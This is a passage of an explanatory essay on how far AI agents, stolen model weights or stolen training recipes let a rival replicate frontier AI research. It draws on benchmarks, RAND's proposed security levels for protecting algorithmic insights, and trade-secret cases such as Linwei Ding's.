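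Mistakes also accumulated. In one trial, o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the contestants'. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speed-up, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. A thief who relied on such an agent to follow a long recipe would have had the same problem.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set agents the broader task of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves without looking at the original code. The papers' authors helped break the work down into 8,316 separate requirements, and a language model graded the results. The best agent in the main experiment, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent on average.

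Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning attempted some of the same papers. On three of them, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The participants were allowed to use AI assistants, so their scores may partly reflect help from AI.

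Starace and colleagues found that the papers left some things unspecified, so they asked the papers' authors for clarifications and passed these on to both the people and the agents. Even with this help, skilled people met fewer than half of the requirements in 48 hours. Some of the shortfall came from the strict marking, since the researchers did not expect even the authors' own code to earn full marks.

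Writing the code was also easier than making the experiment work. The o1 agent scored 43.4 percent when graders judged only whether the code looked right, but 24.4 percent on the full test, which also required the code to run and produce the paper's results.

### Better agents, mixed results

The agents of 2026 are much more capable. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley introduced in early December. The researchers took the published code of 48 computer science papers and deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 papers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 26 each, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22.

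This test resembles the situation of a thief who has most of a developer's code but lacks one important piece. The agents could often supply the missing piece, and their version was better than the authors' own. An agent that fills the gap in its own way is just as useful to a thief, who doesn't need a faithful copy.

GPT-6 Astra did far worse on PaperBenchX, a test from the company UniPat AI that uses 93 papers from the sciences. It had the best result of the ten setups tested but fully reproduced only 13 of the papers (13.98 percent), according to *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！* by the Chinese technology site 量子位 (2026). Full reproduction is a harsher measure than PaperBench's, which gives credit for partial success. The subjects also differ, and include physics simulations. In these, according to the article, a number that matches the paper may come from the wrong physical model or from a simulation that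 stopped too early.

Agents seem to do best when they can check quickly and reliably whether they have succeeded. In FrontierCS 2 an agent could run its code and see how well it performed, but no such simple check exists for a physics simulation. In language model training, a small trial run gives a clear score within minutes or hours, so an agent could probably have found most of the fixes that ByteDance's engineers found. But a full-scale run lasts weeks and costs millions of dollars, which leaves few chances to learn from failure.

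In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, asks *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Both can be right, because an agent may reproduce other people's improvements well before it can replace the people who think of them.

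### How much do people still steer?

Benchmarks measure agents working alone, but the companies that build the models use them alongside experienced researchers. The Decoder reports that AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers review it. That share doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

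The following month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress. He may have meant that AI helps with particular tasks such as debugging, which would be consistent with the October report. A company also has reason to sound more confident in an interview than in a safety report.

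In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

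Coding agents needed less human help in October than in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures from November. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

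OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which Meta's engineers had to do themselves when they tried to match GPT-3. Watching a run is easier than deciding how to rescue it, but the figure suggests that a good part of this judgement no longer requires a veteran. But agents succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs and serves a finished model. A thief who copied a secret model with a new architecture would need this software, so experienced programmers would still be valuable.

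Agents have also taken over some teaching. Fortune reported that several OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours, where researchers could bring problems to a colleague, because agents now handle much of that work. Collins's laser builders got this kind of help through visits and phone calls. If an agent can provide it, a newcomer depends less on knowing the right person.

These figures come from companies full of experts, so they are hard to apply to a thief. A human intervention could mean supplying the central idea or just correcting a misunderstanding. A competent team elsewhere could do the same if people mostly contribute ordinary engineering sense, but if they contribute lessons from years of training large models, a thief's staff would not know when the agent had gone wrong. OpenAI's success rates don't separate these two kinds of help.

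### Skill of the hand

Software suits AI agents unusually well because they can work on the code directly, see errors at once, and often try again with little effort. The physicists who measured sapphire had to feel the grease on a thread. A model advising someone at a laboratory bench can't do that, so it depends on what the person notices and chooses to describe.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether models help with manual work. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory with very little guidance. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from an expert.

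The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. About 5 percent of the people who had them completed the whole series, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The group with the models succeeded somewhat more often on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Because only a handful of people in each group completed the whole series, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

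Models helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the size of the gap between their results means little. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models mainly supplied explicit knowledge and the novices lacked practice.

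The laboratory trial doesn't show whether a lack of hand skill held participants back, or whether they planned badly, asked the wrong questions or ran out of time. It also had no group taught by an experienced teacher, so it doesn't show how much better personal instruction would have been. The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better advice.

Some laboratory skills depend more on interpreting what one sees than on handling materials. Biologists learn to read a gel or a plate of bacterial colonies much as Polanyi's medical students learned to recognise diseases. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Its 100 tasks, drawn from real experiments, give a model such images and instrument readings to interpret. A model that did this well could take over part of an expert's judgement while a person still did the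 manual work.

AI development needs little manual skill by comparison. Someone has to replace faulty machines in a data centre, but most of the skill that a training recipe leaves out involves code, data and measurements, which an AI agent can access. How well agents can use a stolen recipe is therefore a poor guide to how well they could use a stolen plan for a physical device.

### Can weights carry know-how?

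If a model can do AI research as an agent, whoever copies its weights could also use it to help train the next model. This weakens the usual contrast between weights, which give a thief one finished model, and a recipe, which gives the means to make more. Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up its developer's research fivefold, and argues that a country that stole it before release could speed up its own research by the same factor.

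That figure is hypothetical, and the gain would probably be smaller for a thief. OpenAI's agents work with its experts, its internal files and many chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that individual researchers at the company run up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day. At the November rental price, that would pay for about 18 servers with eight B300 chips each, running around the clock. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may value its computing differently, but one heavy user could clearly occupy much of a small-scale thief's hardware. The experiments the agents design also need chips.

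Someone who has stolen only a recipe may not need to steal a model. Open-weight models can also work as agents, and anyone can pay to use the best commercial ones, though the provider might notice what they were working on. A stolen model helps only to the extent that it is better at research than these.

Weights might also contain parts of the recipe. A model can memorise text or code that appears often enough in its training data. A developer has a good reason to train an assistant on its internal code and documents, because the assistant would then be more useful to its staff. Banerjee suggests that a thief could extract the company's methods from such a model by asking it questions. One of his readers objected that current models can't explain everything about how their makers trained them, and doubted that the relevant documents were in the training data.

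Zhao and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen the public, record-breaking code during training, in which case a high score on their benchmark could reflect memory instead of skill. Such memory would help a thief, but it is unreliable. A model asked for a setting it has half learned may produce a plausible wrong number, and the thief would have to run experiments to check it.

A company can also give its agents internal knowledge without training on it, by letting them search its files while they work. A thief who took only the weights would not get that knowledge, because it stays in the files. Outsiders cannot easily tell which method a company uses.

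Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. The architecture is the clear example. It is still conjecture that a leading model's weights contain much of the rest of its developer's recipe, and no thief is known to have used a stolen model to complete a stolen recipe. There is firmer evidence that AI agents can rebuild missing pieces of research software and do a growing share of their developers' research tasks.

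A model that has practised thousands of research tasks in training may become good at spotting a failing experiment, even though nobody ever wrote down how to do it. The skill would be tacit, but a thief could copy all of it by copying the model's file, without visiting anyone, being taught or working beside a senior designer for ten years.

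## What does the difference mean for what AI developers protect?

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and let almost nobody read the file, but it can't restrict its methods the same way, because its staff need them every day and keep them in code, documents, messages and their heads. RAND published a study on protecting weights in 2024 and one on protecting algorithmic insights in July 2026. Protecting the insights turned out to depend much more on people.

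### From guarding a file to guarding know-how

RAND's 2024 study matched five levels of security to five kinds of attacker. From level 2 upwards, model weights stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out whole classes of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five kinds of attacker in their study of insights, but they think isolating insights completely is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

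They list 44 ways a company could lose an insight, from software flaws to bribery and break-ins. Thirty-eight of these come from the study of weights. Most of the six new ones exist because people can see, remember and talk about an insight. For example, a former employee may take it to a new job, or a stranger may draw it out in conversation.

Twenty experts in AI research and security contributed to the study, ten at the workshop in San Francisco and ten in their own time. They judged which attackers could use each route and whether the proposed defences would work. The researchers turned the answers into scores and used them to find levels that were too weak or too strict. The scores reflect the experts' judgement of what was possible and don't measure how often thieves use each route.

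The experts worried most about people. They also thought that even the weakest attacker, an amateur with a few days and $1,000, could use several of the routes, because these depend on the company's own mistakes. The table lists some of the measures each level adds to protect insights. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it and the protection for weights at the same level.

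| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, for days | $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers |
| 2 | One professional, for weeks | $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, for months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal barriers between projects, watching for unusual staff behaviour |
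| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year | $10 million | Strict travel rules, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for years | $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels are close to ordinary good practice. Staff would notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole company works. Some of the measures might need government help and take years to prepare. Even level 5 does not guarantee that secrets stay safe. At wartime Los Alamos, staff lived and worked on a guarded site, and Fuchs and Hall still got secrets out.

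### Dividing information among staff

RAND's main proposal for protecting insights is to divide them up, so that each employee sees only what the job requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. By level 4 the company's computers enforce it, and an administrator with wide powers in one project can't open another project's files. A spy who got a job at the company could still steal some of the methods, but not all of them.

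Los Alamos gives some reason to expect that dividing knowledge among staff would limit what any one of them could pass on. The British scientists who had been there could not remake the parts of the bomb that other people had worked on. But one well-placed person may still know a great deal, as Fuchs did.

Dividing information also makes work harder for the people it is meant to protect. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, which is hard when nobody may work on more than one of the most secret projects. A company with strict barriers might run the same experiment twice, as the Soviet bomb program did when it hid the stolen American results from most of its physicists.

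AI agents make the barriers harder to maintain. An assistant is more useful if it can search all of a company's files, but it may then reveal one project's methods to staff on another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about this. They also propose controlling the use of secret methods as training data from level 2 onwards, since a model may memorise them.

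### Which loss would be worse?

RAND's 2024 study gave priority to protecting model weights, as Brundage does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because developers can keep using them to improve later models. But a thief without the means to train a model could do little with these insights except sell them.

Each year, better methods have roughly tripled what a given amount of computing can achieve, and the computing used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold. The combined increase is about fifteenfold a year. A rival that stole every new method but could not get any more chips would still improve threefold a year, while falling behind the leaders by a factor of five each year.

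The right priority therefore depends on whom the developer fears. A criminal group with a few rented servers would gain far more from the weights. A well-equipped rival whose own model is nearly as good might gain more from the methods, since the stolen model would soon be out of date. A developer can also protect the two at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

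Insights also differ in how long they stay valuable. Some give an advantage for only weeks before another company finds them or something better replaces them. Selling a product can also give an idea away, as when OpenAI's o1 showed that long reasoning worked. Training code and records of failed experiments are better candidates for strong protection, because outsiders can't see them in the product and nobody could memorise them all.

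### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents containing the company's AI know-how by copying them to a personal account between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

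More than 2,000 of the pages contained trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. These secrets covered how to build and run the systems used to train models, rather than a model's weights or the recipe for making one.

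While still at Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Beijing startup and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. The Wire China reports that in November 2023 he told investors in Beijing he would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. That December, Google's security staff questioned him about 66 files, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. They found the other files after a tip at the end of the month.

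In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that, by late 2023, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

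In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

There is little evidence that the documents helped anyone. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents or opened them after uploading them. He did send a startup investor, MiraclePlus, a video that prosecutors said explained technology Google had built. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued he copied more documents when investors asked for technical details. The government's experts testified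 that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyer replied that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them.

Nobody had the chance to test the experts' claim. When the FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, Zhisuan was about three months old and had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. Even with perfect documents, it would have needed many more engineers and a great deal of money for chips.

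The case also shows why RAND wants companies to limit employees to the information they need for their work. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice. A need-to-know rule would have reduced the number of people who could steal them, but it might not have stopped Ding, because he worked on these systems.

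### Does hiring move more know-how than files do?

The chairman of the Beijing startup asked Ding to tell his software team about an internal Google library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not after a person had left the job. Under the law, however, a secret carried in memory can still be a secret. But a company will find it much harder to prove that a former employee remembered something than that he copied a file.

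Elon Musk's company xAI met this difficulty when it accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former employees. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June 2026. *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer, Xuechen Li, to take trade secrets. xAI had rewritten its complaint once, but *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Law360) reports that the new version still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling does not settle how much OpenAI lawfully learned from the skill of the people it hired.

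Copied files are easier to bring to court than know-how an engineer carries in their head. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, downloaded thousands of files from a protected Google server. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen and ordered him to pay about $756,000 to Waymo, the successor to Google's program, according to the US Department of Justice. An engineer who brings good judgement to a new employer leaves no download log, so court records probably make files look more important than they are.

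However, Ding's job search suggests that skill doesn't always transfer to a new employer. One company's technical staff doubted that a Google engineer would adapt, because Google had built most of its infrastructure itself. Another thought he had too little experience of developing graphics chips. Investors who heard his pitch wanted a deeper explanation of how he would build the system. Part of what an engineer can do at Google depends on the company's tools and the engineer's colleagues there.

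Hiring and copying also transfer different knowledge. A new employee can explain a compact insight, remember which experiments failed, and notice when a run is going wrong, but can't recite a whole training pipeline's code. A rival gains most by getting both the person and the copied files, as Pakistan did with Khan. Hiring may transfer more know-how because it is legal and common, but nobody has measured this.

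### Keeping weapons scientists at home

Governments tried to control both nuclear weapons documents and weapons scientists. The United States kept weapon designs secret even from Britain after 1946. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not take their skills abroad.

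The feared mass departure never happened, but the grants may not be the reason, since successful programs seldom relied on foreigners anyway. If the reports that Iran hired Danilenko are right, the grants didn't stop everyone. They also did nothing about the foreign trainees in Russia, who worried Carrigan more.

A similar policy for AI would have to cover many more people. Nuclear weapons scientists worked for governments under secrecy rules they had accepted, whereas AI researchers move between private companies that compete to hire them. Pay may persuade some of them to stay, but tight limits on travel or future jobs could drive others away and make it harder to recruit from abroad.

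Governments can also put pressure on whoever pays for the move. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Ding's company, as well as MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions bar Americans from investing in any of the five. This may make other investors more careful about founders who arrive with a former employer's technology, though a Chinese investor that doesn't need American money has less to lose.

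### What secrecy costs

The RAND experts largely agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth that loss for a particular company. Most of the experts with an intelligence background thought that physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

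Secrecy can also cause a company to lose its own knowledge. The easiest way to keep a method from a thief is not to write it down, but failing to write things down was part of how the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank. A developer whose staff often change jobs needs good records more than most, but a thief would want those same records.

Some leakage may therefore be acceptable. If a rival is likely to find a method within a few months, a company that slows its own research to hide the method could lose more than it gains. Other people can also benefit, as they did from ByteDance's published fixes. A technique that improves medical reasoning may do more good if many developers have it.

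This argument is weaker for methods that could make dangerous abilities cheap to obtain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to techniques that improve a model after its main training, though they take no position on which insights companies should share. A small group without the chips to train its own model could apply such techniques to an open-weight one. But a company may not know how dangerous a technique is until its staff have tried it widely, and by then many of them could explain it to a new employer.
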